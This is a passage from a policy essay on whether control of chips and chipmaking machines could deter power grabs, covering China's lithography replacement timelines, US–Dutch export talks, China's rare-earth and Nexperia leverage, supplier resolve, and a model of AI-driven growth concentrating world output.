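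Chinese chipmakers also rushed to buy lithography machines. ASML shipped 129 DUV immersion machines in 2024, about 90 of them to Chinese buyers, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls. The Netherlands had waited until September 2024 to extend its licensing to more of these machines, which left the chipmakers two years to buy them.

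*Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, found that state-owned companies provided most of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024. The share of each toolmaker's worldwide revenue that came from these companies more than doubled between 2022 and 2024.

These purchases lengthened China's stock time, which left more years to work on replacements, but they did not make China independent. China's share of ASML's machine sales has since fallen from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026) and to 14% in the second quarter of 2026 (TrendForce, *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years*, 2026). The fall could mean that China needs fewer foreign machines, but it could also mean that Chinese companies bought early, that controls blocked some orders, or that the AI boom raised sales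 elsewhere.

Domestic toolmakers supplied 35% of the equipment Chinese factories bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier and above the government's 30% target, according to Chinese industry figures cited by Tom's Hardware. Factories adding capacity must now buy at least half the equipment for it from domestic suppliers.

A factory needs every step in the process, so an average like this is a poor measure of whether it could run without foreign suppliers. China's domestic companies supplied more than 40% of the machines that etch wafers or deposit thin films, 25% of measuring equipment and 18% of lithography machines, mostly for older chips and packaging. They have less than 1% of the market for the photoresists that DUV machines use, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. If China built its own lithography machines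 but still needed Japanese photoresist, Japan would keep some leverage.

### Making advanced chips with older machines

Without EUV machines, SMIC makes its most advanced chips by multiple patterning, in which a DUV machine prints one fine layer in several passes. Each pass prints part of the pattern, so the finished lines are closer together than the machine could print in a single pass. The passes have to line up almost perfectly, so each extra one adds cost and another chance of a defect.

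A 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and SMIC must repeat the dozen or so most critical ones two to four times. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that SMIC therefore needs 1.5 to 2 times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. SMIC's 5-nanometre process reportedly costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%.

Practice can improve yields considerably. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* cites a Financial Times report from early 2025 that the yield of Huawei's Ascend AI chips had risen from 20% to 40% in about a year. With that improvement, SMIC has to print two and a half chips instead of five to get one that works, so the same factory doubles its output without new machines. The figures came from anonymous sources, but TSMC and Samsung also used multiple patterning at 7 nanometres, as SMIC does, before they switched to EUV.

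A rough calculation shows that lithography does not currently limit Huawei's output. An immersion machine running nonstop could make about 2.4 million wafer exposures a year, so the 90 machines China bought in 2024 could make about 216 million. If each wafer needed 100 exposures, they could process more than 2 million wafers a year. Huawei's reported goal for 2026 is 1.6 million processor dies, the main pieces of silicon in its AI chips. If 60 dies fit on a wafer and 40% of them work, Huawei would need about 67,000 wafers, or roughly 3% of what those machines could process.

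Real machines stop for maintenance, and most of them make other chips, but the margin is still large. Other equipment, yields and the shortage of high-bandwidth memory probably matter more. Huawei also met much of its recent demand from stock. It reportedly shipped 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, but most contained dies that TSMC made before the sanctions took effect. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that China's current capacity is only 1–2% of the American-led chip industry's.

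Huawei estimates that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but it gave no figures and admits that each chip is less powerful, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Huawei does not have to compete with Nvidia's best products there, because export controls keep them out. Huawei also said it has no plans to export AI chips on a large scale, because it cannot meet demand at home. A usurper in another country who wanted to replace American chips with Chinese ones might therefore have to wait.

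### How long until China makes its own lithography machines

In July 2026 a source told Reuters that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna had begun producing immersion DUV chipmaking machines (Potkin, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*). The company plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML makes about 130 a year. The Chinese machines still need testing, and an earlier prototype from one of the teams that Aishengna absorbed resembled an ASML model from 2008. TrendForce (2026) reports that most parts are Chinese but some critical ones come from Japan. Japan might therefore be able to stop production.

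China's EUV project is at a much earlier stage. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype earlier that year. The prototype fills most of a factory floor and generates EUV light but has not made a working chip. The builders salvaged parts from older machines and bought others through middlemen, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’*. The article identifies the mirrors as one of the biggest remaining problems. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

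The light source is another weak point. One Chinese research group has reached about 100 watts, compared with about 600 watts in ASML's production machines. In autumn 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex displayed a source that it says produces over 15 watts. It did not switch the machine on and expects to need another three to five years to commercialise the technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*.

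The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses ASML's history to estimate when China could mass-produce advanced chips with its own lithography machines. It matches the best Chinese machine to an earlier ASML one, then adds the years ASML and its customers took to reach mass production. A Chinese immersion prototype from 2025 resembles ASML's machines of about 2007. ASML introduced a machine suitable for 7-nanometre chips eight years later, and TSMC was selling such chips after 11 years. At the same pace, China would reach those stages in 2033 and 2036. The Shenzhen EUV prototype is closest to demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before TSMC used EUV for 5-nanometre chips. China would reach that stage between 2037 and 2039.

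Both ranges are wider when counted from the start of each country's research programme instead. In the table, the replacement time for EUV starts in 2019, when the Netherlands first blocked exports to China. China can still buy immersion machines, so their replacement time starts from a hypothetical complete ban at the end of 2026.

| Milestone | Source of the estimate | Date | Replacement time |
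|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines in high volume | The bank UBS | 2028–2031 | 2–5 years |
| Immersion DUV machines good enough for commercial 7-nanometre chips | AI Futures Project | 2032–2038 | 6–12 years |
| First working chips from the EUV prototype | Chinese government target | 2028 | 9 years |
| First working chips from the EUV prototype | People close to the project | 2030 | 11 years |
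| Chinese EUV machines | UBS | Unlikely before 2036 | At least 17 years |
| Commercial 5-nanometre chips made with Chinese EUV | AI Futures Project | 2037–2044 | 18–25 years |

These estimates disagree less than they seem to, because making a first chip is much easier than reaching commercial production. ASML's history could also make China's timeline look too long or too short. China may move faster because it is copying a machine that works, whereas ASML had to find out whether EUV would work at all, and because one of China's leading researchers used to work for ASML. It may move more slowly because many of its suppliers grew out of university laboratories, while ASML could rely on Zeiss, Trumpf and the world's best chipmakers. Company claims are of little help. The AI Futures Project found that the Chinese toolmaker SMEE had made no commercial sales of its 90-nanometre machine since 2011,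 yet SMEE now says that its newer machines have processed more than 10 million wafers on production lines, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*.

The immersion estimates differ enough to change a ruler's decision. Suppose suppliers threatened to stop selling and servicing immersion machines, and his factories began to suffer after 18 months. With the same arbitrary loss, discount rate and even chance of a cut-off as before, his expected loss would be 9.5 if China could replace the machines in four years and 22.7 if it needed nine. A ruler who stood to gain 10 would be deterred only in the second case.

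### Whether the controls hastened self-sufficiency

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times argues in *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* that years of restrictions sped up China's effort to build an AI industry that needs fewer American chips. CNAS counters that the effort began before the restrictions. China founded SMEE in 2002 to build DUV lithography machines, started another lithography programme in 2008 and made EUV a national goal in 2015, four years before the Netherlands blocked EUV exports.

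Both claims can be true, because the Chinese government and its chipmakers wanted different things. For years the state paid for Chinese machines that few factories wanted, since foreign ones produced more working chips at lower cost. The controls gave those factories a reason to buy Chinese machines. The memory maker YMTC got about half its equipment from American suppliers until the United States restricted it in 2022, and is now moving towards factories with mostly domestic machines, according to TrendForce. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, earned more than four times as much in the first nine months of 2025 as in all of 2020.

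Real customers matter because a toolmaker learns what is wrong with a machine by running it in a working factory. Consistent with this, Chinese companies have gained most in etching and deposition, where American controls were strict, and least in lithography, where ASML could still sell many machines. But lithography is also the hardest technology to copy, so this pattern does not prove that the controls caused the gains.

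The controls also delayed China's most advanced chips. SMIC introduced 14-nanometre chips in 2019 and 7-nanometre chips in 2022, each about four years after TSMC's comparable process. TSMC began making 5-nanometre chips in 2020, so with the same gap SMIC would have had a viable version in 2024, but its yields were apparently still too low in 2026. SMIC had ordered an EUV machine in 2018 and never received it. On this rough comparison, the controls had set SMIC back at least two years by 2026, and the delay is still growing.

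Some of the delay might have happened anyway, since each generation of chips is harder to make than the last. The controls also took effect gradually, which gave China time to stockpile. An earlier and stricter ban might have delayed China longer, or might have pushed its chipmakers to adopt domestic machines sooner.

Dutch and Japanese toolmakers make a similar argument against a ban on servicing, according to Rhodium Group. They say a ban would help China do without them sooner, and that they would no longer see what happens inside Chinese factories. They also earn money from servicing, so they have a financial interest in opposing a ban.

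China has spent heavily to get this far. The third round of its national chip fund is worth $47.5 billion, and the EUV programme reportedly employs more than 3,000 researchers. Huawei leads a network of about 2,000 companies, and its founder is aiming for about 70% self-sufficiency by 2028, according to American Affairs. Even so, in March 2026 SMIC's co-founder and the heads of three other Chinese chip companies called the domestic tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". Few other countries could afford a programme this large or offer their companies as big a market.

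### Russia's indirect purchases

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western countries and their partners banned exports of many chips and machines to Russia. Russia found new sellers for most of these products instead of making them itself. Its imports fell at first, but within a year traders were sending it Western-designed chips through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and other places.

The Kyiv School of Economics calculated in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) that Russia's imports of military-related goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only 10% below their pre-invasion level. That figure measures what Russia paid, so higher prices could hide a larger fall in quantity. If prices had risen by half, for example, Russia would have received 40% fewer goods. The Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies later found that Chinese exporters' prices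 for restricted goods rose by 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, and by 9% for other buyers.

A missile needs a small number of chips, many of them cheap and widely available, so smugglers can carry enough for a whole production run. A large data centre needs tens of thousands of matching accelerators, along with memory, networking equipment and repairs. Smugglers have moved some advanced AI chips, but Russia's success in smuggling ordinary chips is weak evidence that a ruler could build a large AI workforce this way.

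### Replacement times compared

Most of the times and costs below are approximate, and the last column gives the main reason not to attribute the whole result to the cut-off.

| Input and target | Time to partial replacement | Cost | Remaining dependence | What the comparison lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, Germany from 1936 | About 8 years to reach peak output | Several times the import price | Romanian oil | A Germany that feared blockade but was not planning a war |
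| Oil, South Africa from 1973 | 5–6 years for a new plant, with a known process | About 6 billion rand for two plants, plus 22 billion in higher oil prices | Half or more of its liquid fuel | South Africa without the rise in world oil prices |
| Weapons, South Africa from 1977 | Several years for guns; never for modern fighters | Unknown | Aircraft and foreign designs | South Africa without its wars in Angola and Namibia |
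| Rare earths, Japan from 2010 | Months to use less; about 2 years for a new refinery | $250 million for Lynas, plus much higher prices until 2012 | About 60% of imports from China a decade later | The same industries without the growth of electric cars and wind power |
| Hydrogen fluoride, South Korea from 2019 | 6–12 months | Part of a 7.8 trillion won programme | Raw materials from China | A complete refusal by Japan |
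| Photoresist, South Korea from 2019 | Incomplete after 3 years | Part of the same programme | 77% of imports from Japan | A complete refusal by Japan |
| Phone processors, Huawei from 2020 | 3 years | Undisclosed | Foreign lithography machines and chemicals | Huawei with continued access to TSMC |
| EUV machines, China from 2019 | None after 7 years; estimates run from 9 to 25 | Unknown; more than 3,000 researchers | Complete | China with EUV machines but the same industrial policy |
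| Ordinary chips, Russia from 2022 | Less than a year, through new sellers | Price rises of up to 87% | Nearly complete, now mainly on China | Russia with no willing sellers |

All these targets already had large industries, skilled engineers and governments that could pay for years of losses. Countries without these advantages appear less often in such comparisons because they have few replacement programmes to study. The ruler of a mid-sized country with no chip factories could not expect to make advanced accelerators soon enough to help him. He would have to find a willing seller with chips to spare, and his replacement time would depend on how long that took. Russia needed less than a year to do this for ordinary chips.

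## Whether supplier states would use their position

Dependence on foreign chips does not deter a ruler who expects the suppliers to keep selling, even if he could not replace the chips for ten years. Nobody can measure supplier resolve (*q*) directly, because the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines have apparently never had to decide whether to cut off a major customer after a power grab. The nearest evidence comes from disputes in which governments used supply chokepoints for other purposes, and from what officials later said about those disputes.

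### The US–Dutch talks on DUV machines

Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether ASML gives the Netherlands any influence over the United States. ASML should be the easiest case because it is the only maker of EUV machines. If it doesn't give the Dutch government influence, a mid-sized country with a weaker chokepoint is unlikely to have any.

The study, a 2026 preview of a longer paper, uses interviews with former senior American and Dutch officials about their talks on selling DUV immersion machines to China. Dylan coded the answers by the reasons officials gave and compared them with the public record.

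| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment to China and asks allies to follow |
| January 2023 | President Biden raises DUV machines with Prime Minister Rutte, and the two governments reach an unpublished deal |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands announces licensing for the most precise DUV immersion machines |
| October 2023 | The United States claims control over slightly older ASML models with any American content, if they are going to advanced Chinese factories |
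| September 2024 | The Netherlands starts licensing those models itself, which ends the American claim over them |
| December 2024 | The United States extends the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made chip equipment |

Parts of this record seem to show that the Dutch had leverage. The United States restricted its own toolmakers first, which a senior US official called a "down payment" on allied cooperation. The Dutch also took months to act. In September 2023 they issued licences that let ASML keep shipping restricted machines until January, and China reportedly received 37 DUV machines in October and November.

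In interviews, however, former officials said that the Dutch and American governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and that the Dutch would not have imposed the controls when they did without American pressure. When Washington noticed how many machines ASML was shipping, it complained, and the Dutch revoked some of the licences. The Dutch had gained ASML time to make sales, but had not changed American policy.

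The United States could have applied the foreign direct product rule, which one former official called a "pistol on the table", from the start. Asked why they had waited, former US officials mainly cited Biden's commitment to working with allies. Some also feared that foreign companies would remove American parts from their products, a concern the Centre for European Reform (2024) had also reported. None named Dutch retaliation as a reason for delay.

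The interviews are useful evidence of how American officials saw the Dutch, but officials who regret having been too patient may remember the Dutch as weaker than they seemed at the time. The Dutch also never threatened to withhold machines from American customers, so the interviews show that an unspoken threat did not worry Washington, but not that an explicit one would have failed.

### How Washington could answer in kind

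Dylan concludes that a mid-sized country has leverage over a leading power only under three conditions. It must control something the leading power cannot easily replace. The leading power must lose more from a cut-off than the mid-sized country. And the mid-sized country must be able to withstand retaliation, including in other areas such as finance or defence, for long enough to matter.

ASML meets only the first condition, because its machines depend on American parts and technology. ASML gets its light source from San Diego, uses inspection tools developed in San Jose, and has a large research site in Connecticut. It makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy.

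The U.S. foreign direct product rule turns this dependence into legal authority. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that the December 2024 version covers certain foreign-made chip equipment containing any American-origin chip. A chip counts as American if an American machine helped make it, which includes practically every chip in the world.

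Suppose the Dutch government refused to license EUV machines for the United States after a power grab there. The new ruler could stop Cymer, ASML's American subsidiary, from shipping light sources, and ASML then could not build EUV machines for anyone. The ruler could also use US export rules to block sales of finished machines to Taiwan and South Korea. American chip companies would suffer badly, but the Netherlands might lose the main business of its most valuable company. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

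Congress has considered making such pressure routine. The MATCH Act, as introduced, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American controls on China. If they refused, the United States would extend its own controls to any machine with a single American component (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*). The Dutch government sent a delegation to lobby against the bill.

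### Would Europe treat an unlawful government differently?

Talks between allies may be poor evidence of how supplier states would respond to a power grab. In 2022 the Dutch government was dealing with a lawful American president over sales to China, and it partly shared his concerns about that country, so it had no reason to risk the alliance. If an American president had cancelled elections and arrested his opponents, Dutch voters might demand a response, and the alliance might already be collapsing. Governments accept larger losses when they feel threatened, as European countries did when they cut their purchases of Russian oil and gas after 2022.

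This objection is fair, but it affects only part of the calculation. An unlawful American government would have the same control over Cymer and would probably use it more freely, because Biden's officials held back out of respect for allies and a usurper might not.

The dispute over Greenland in January 2026 was a milder test. President Trump was pressing Denmark to give up the territory, and the Dutch think tank DenkWerk proposed restricting ASML's exports to put pressure on the United States, according to NL Times' *Block U.S. from EU markets, restrict ASML exports, Dutch think tank urges*. The threat to an ally's territory made the idea respectable, but it did not become policy. Six months later, Casteels wrote that the Netherlands had only ever restrained ASML under American pressure.

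Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* points out that the Netherlands gave up billions of dollars in Chinese sales on the assumption that the United States was a reliable partner. If that assumption failed, the Dutch could relax their controls on China, which would cost them less than imposing controls on the United States. This would hurt an American ruler who cared about staying ahead of China, but it would not reduce his own supply of chips. Washington could also try to block the sales to China with the foreign direct product rule.

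### What China's rare-earth controls won

China has been much more willing to use a chokepoint against the United States. In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. In October it added five more and claimed authority over foreign products that contained Chinese rare earths, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers foreign products made with American technology.

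Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a one-year truce at the end of that month. China suspended the October controls and promised to curb chemicals used to make fentanyl. In return, Washington lowered some tariffs and delayed its month-old Affiliates Rule for a year, according to Tan's *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (2026). That rule would have extended American export restrictions to any company at least half-owned by a restricted one.

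The two leaders settled several disputes at once, so nobody can say how much rare earths contributed to each concession. Still, China met all three of Dylan's conditions. The United States had no quick substitute, its manufacturers stood to lose far more than China's miners, and China had already endured months of high tariffs.

Like the concessions, China's relaxation of its export controls was limited and temporary. On 9 November 2026, a day before the October controls were due to return, China extended their suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027. The licensing that began in April 2025 had never stopped as of 1 December, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China also has a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and it extended its pause on that ban until 27 January. It still forbids exports for American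 military use, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

Washington renewed some concessions of its own in November, including 178 tariff exemptions for Chinese goods. But it complained that China had not kept its promises on minerals and farm purchases, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). On 25 November, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese imports. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December.

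China grants relief for short periods, so it can ask for something each time a deadline approaches. A supplier that wanted to restrain a would-be usurper could do the same with short licences. But each deadline gives the customer a reason to look for other suppliers, as American officials have been urging their allies to do.

### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in airbags, lights and power systems. In December 2024 the United States restricted exports to Wingtech, and in September 2025 the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia. The Dutch government then took control of Nexperia under a Cold War emergency law. It said that the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, had a conflict of interest, and that crucial technology might leave Europe.

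In early October China blocked exports of Nexperia chips, more than 70% of which go there for assembly, testing or packaging. By late October Volvo and Volkswagen were warning that factories might close. China began to ease the ban on 1 November, after the Trump–Xi truce, and the Dutch government gave up its control of Nexperia later that month, according to Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages*.

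China therefore got the Dutch government to retreat within about six weeks, but it did not get everything it presumably wanted. A Dutch court has kept Wingtech from controlling Nexperia, and the company remains split between its Dutch and Chinese operations, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*. In November 2026 another Dutch ruling restricted Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia, and Wingtech replied that the ruling had no effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*). Courts can hold out against a foreign threat after their government gives in, but a usurper with obedient judges would not have this complication.

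| Pressure | What it sought | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| United States on the Netherlands, 2022–24 | Fewer chip machines for China | Dutch licensing, after a rush of shipments |
| China on the United States, 2025 | Relief from tariffs and export controls | Lower tariffs and a one-year delay of the Affiliates Rule |
| Netherlands on Wingtech, 2025 | Keeping Nexperia's technology in Europe | A company split in two |
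| China on the Netherlands, 2025 | Apparently, the return of Nexperia to its owner | The government withdrew, but the court did not |

None of these threats sought to change who governed a country. The closest was a demand about who ran a company. Tan cites court documents in which Dutch officials told Nexperia that Washington might exempt the company if it removed Zhang. A usurper would resist much harder if the demand were that he give up power, so the same threat would probably achieve less against him than China achieved with rare earths.

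### Legal authority in the supplier states

The United States can restrict a product, a named buyer, a particular use or the work of its own citizens abroad. Its allies have fewer powers, and according to CSIS, none has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. The EU has no list of restricted buyers for export controls and has to use sanctions instead, which need the agreement of all 27 member governments. Japan has such a list, but it covers only buyers linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

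Allies can still restrict exports on their own. Article 9 of the EU's export regulation lets a member state restrict a product that isn't on the EU's control list for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Netherlands used it for its 2023 controls on DUV lithography machines. Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment under a 1949 trade law.

Export restrictions based on human rights could be useful against a usurper. Bradford, Li and Waxman write in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that the EU's 2021 rules restrict exports to buyers likely to use the products for internal repression. But these rules concern how a buyer uses a product, not how he came to power. If a usurper took over without violence, suppliers might have no legal reason to refuse him until he started arresting people.

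Another gap in allied export controls is that, according to CSIS, they cover services only when these relate to weapons of mass destruction. The Dutch government could therefore block a machine or a spare part with a licence rule, but it might need a different law to stop ASML's engineers from servicing machines abroad. This matters because a loss of servicing is one of the few cutoffs that might affect a chip factory within a year or so.

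Even a willing government takes time to enforce export controls. The Netherlands and Japan announced theirs in March 2023, but Japan did not enforce them until July and the Netherlands until September. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment in June and July came to $5 billion, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. In the deterrence formula, a delay between announcement and enforcement lengthens the ruler's stock time.

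Joint procedures are slower still. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate export controls, needs unanimous consent to add a product, which can take three years. Russia is a member, and the founding document forbids controls aimed at any one state. A smaller group could agree faster, as the United States, the Netherlands and Japan did in 2023. But that deal was secret, and CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* noted that the Dutch might never publish some changes to their licensing. A secret policy can still block shipments, but it can't deter people planning a power grab if they don't know about it.

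### What a cut-off would cost the supplier

A government deciding on a cut-off has to weigh an uncertain benefit against losses that start immediately. Let *W* be the value it places on restoring lawful government in the other country, and *a* the amount by which a cut-off raises the chance of that happening. *M* is its companies' lost sales and *R* the expected cost of retaliation. It should act if

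*a* · *W* > *M* + *R*.

With invented values of *W* = 100, *a* = 0.1, *M* = 5 and *R* = 16, the benefit is 10 and the cost is 21, so the government does nothing. If it could share the retaliation equally with four other governments, its own cost would fall to 8.2 and it would act.

Schenk (2026), in *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond*, makes roughly this case for moving export controls to EU level. At present the Dutch government makes every export decision about ASML and bears any punishment for it. Bradford and colleagues explain that member states have kept their authority over national security, so the EU can agree to open trade in chips but cannot easily restrict it. Washington and Beijing can both exploit the resulting divisions. The EU has an Anti-Coercion Instrument for responding jointly to economic pressure on a member, but Innovation Origins reported disagreement over whether it would cover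 ASML's situation.

The lost sales alone could be large, since China provided about a third of ASML's machine sales in 2025. Less than 1% of the company's 2025 revenue came from Europe, so European customers could not make up for the loss of any big foreign market. The Dutch government could compensate ASML, but Dutch taxpayers would then be paying to protect another country's constitution.

*R* is largest for countries that rely on the target for their defence. The Netherlands is in NATO and flies American fighter aircraft, American troops are stationed in Japan and South Korea, and Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States. Defence was part of the discussion over ASML from the beginning. US Defense Department officials met Dutch counterparts in late 2018 and January 2019, before the Netherlands stopped EUV exports to China, according to Bocconi University's *Why ASML is the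 EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, which gives it perhaps the strongest economic hold on an American usurper, but it would also take the greatest risk by using that hold.

### Rivals ready to sell

When several countries make the same product, a cut-off works only if all of them take part. If three countries could supply a usurper and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all three refuse is 0.8³, or about 51%. If each has a 50% chance of refusing, it falls to 12.5%.

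The opposite holds when each country controls a different essential step, because the ruler then needs every supplier to keep selling. Suppose a ruler in the United States needs Dutch machines, Japanese photoresist, Korean memory and Taiwanese chips, and each country has only a 10% chance of cutting him off. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, which is above the 28% that deters the ruler in the slow-replacement example.

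The weakest part of this calculation is its assumption that the four countries would decide independently. All four would fear the same retaliation, and each would probably watch what the others did. If they all decide the same way, the chance falls back to 10%. The ruler could also offer one of them better terms to keep it selling.

Existing coalitions are under strain. Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese companies gave up Chinese sales to keep advanced chips out of China, but Washington then allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, which manufacturers cannot make without EUV machines. Tan argues that allies will not keep accepting losses if the United States changes the rules to suit itself. The United States has also lost many of the officials who negotiated earlier agreements, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. A country trying to organise a cut-off of the United States would have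 to build a coalition without the government that usually leads one.

### When erosion counts as a seizure

Governments hesitate to declare that a power grab has occurred, even when the facts are clear. American law bars most aid to a government after a military coup against an elected leader. When Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi in 2013, the Obama administration decided it did not have to say whether this was a coup. After the July 2023 coup in Niger, the United States took eleven weeks to formally determine that one had occurred. These cases would give someone planning a power grab reason to doubt that even a legally required penalty would be imposed promptly, or at all.

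A ruler who removes checks one at a time is harder to judge. The European Parliament opened proceedings against Hungary in 2018, eight years after Viktor Orbán returned to office, and EU governments did not freeze a large amount of Hungary's funding until December 2022. The EU took this long even though it knew Hungarian law in detail and had a formal duty to protect democracy among its members. Suppliers watching a more distant country would have no such duty and no detailed knowledge of its laws.

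Acting sooner would mean more mistakes. Suppose suppliers monitor 100 governments, two of which are taking over their countries. A test that catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag, on average, 1.6 usurpers and 4.9 lawful governments. If suppliers cut off every government flagged, about three in four cut-offs would hit lawful ones. This would raise *q*₀, the risk to rulers who behave lawfully. A stricter test would avoid most of these errors but would give a real usurper more years to stockpile.

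Suppliers could reduce the problem by choosing a few easily observed events that would trigger a supply cutoff, such as a cancelled national election, troops closing a parliament or a leader staying on after his term ends. A careful ruler would avoid these and might still gain nearly complete control. The rule would at least force him to keep holding elections, which he might lose.

### Suppliers with other aims

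A supplier may also prefer the usurper. The United States withheld some weapons from Egypt in October 2013, after a coup. It released them in March 2015, when the coup's leader was president, because it wanted his help against militant groups. A government that controls a chokepoint may care more about bases, oil or support against a rival than about how its customer took power.

Allied democracies have a stronger interest in American democracy than in Egypt's. Forethought, the institute where Tom Davidson works, argues that they would expect a democratic United States to be a more dependable ally. But its plan for using chip supplies aims to secure access to advanced American AI for countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, rather than to protect American democracy. If necessary, these countries would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead, an idea Forethought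 admits is far outside mainstream politics.

An American usurper could accept that bargain by promising the suppliers equal access to the best AI systems in exchange for uninterrupted deliveries. That access could be worth more to them than any sale they would lose by acting against him. The suppliers could therefore use their leverage to secure access and stay silent about the power grab instead of punishing it.

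Governments also use such leverage against lawful rulers. CSIS's *Why Greenland Could Spur Europe's Digital Awakening* reports that the US commerce secretary linked relief from steel tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules, and that the State Department sanctioned a former European commissioner, Thierry Breton, over alleged online censorship. Elected governments had passed the digital rules. Promises of restraint have not always lasted. Sanne van der Lugt, a Dutch expert on China, told Innovation Origins that when the Netherlands agreed to stop EUV exports, part of the understanding was that it would not have to limit exports of older DUV machines. A few years later, Washington asked it to limit those too.

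### Rough values for supplier resolve

A ruler is deterred by the extra risk he takes on by seizing power, *q* − *q*₀. The figures below are rough judgements of that extra risk based on the evidence above, not measurements. The risk is that at least one major supplier cuts off supplies for long enough to hurt.

| Ruler in | After an open coup or self-coup | After gradual removal of checks | Main reason |
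|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 10% | Under 5% | Suppliers fear retaliation and depend on American defence |
| China | Under 5% | Close to zero | Suppliers already withhold what they are willing to withhold |
| Mid-sized country | 30–50% | Under 10% | Suppliers lose little by acting, but may want the ruler as a partner |

The figure for China is low because the United States and its allies already restrict its access to advanced chips and EUV machines, regardless of who governs it. If a Chinese leader removed the remaining limits on his power, they could withhold little more than servicing, chemicals and less advanced machines.

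Only a ruler who openly seized power in a mid-sized country would clearly face more than the 28% needed in the slow-replacement example. He is also the most likely to find another seller.

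## Whether advanced AI would end the dependence

The replacement times measured so far come from projects in which people did nearly all the work. If AI could do the work of engineers and factory staff, a ruler might replace a foreign chip machine in months instead of years, and the suppliers' threat would be much weaker. No country has AI this capable, so the case for expecting this consists only of models and scenarios.

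### How one country might outgrow the rest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the leading AI country could end up producing nearly everything the world makes. He assumes the country develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to include automating both mental and physical work. Today a richer country cannot quickly turn its extra output into more workers. With AGI, it could spend that output on chips and robots, then spend what they produce on more chips and robots.

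Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* sets the pace. At any moment the economy grows at the rate *kY*, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output and the other countries, trading as one bloc, have 40%. With *k* = 0.001, the leader starts out growing at 6% a year and the others at 4%.

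| Years | Leader's output | Others' output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The equation gives infinite output before year 17, so it can only apply until physical limits slow growth. Davidson also notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly, and he calls his own conclusions speculative.

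Davidson considers the objection that a country with a quarter of world output, like the United States today, could not do this alone, because the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and grow faster. The leader would need more than half of world output. He thinks AI could raise the American share that far, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A 25% share cannot rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American to foreign output did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%, close to his figure of about 70%.

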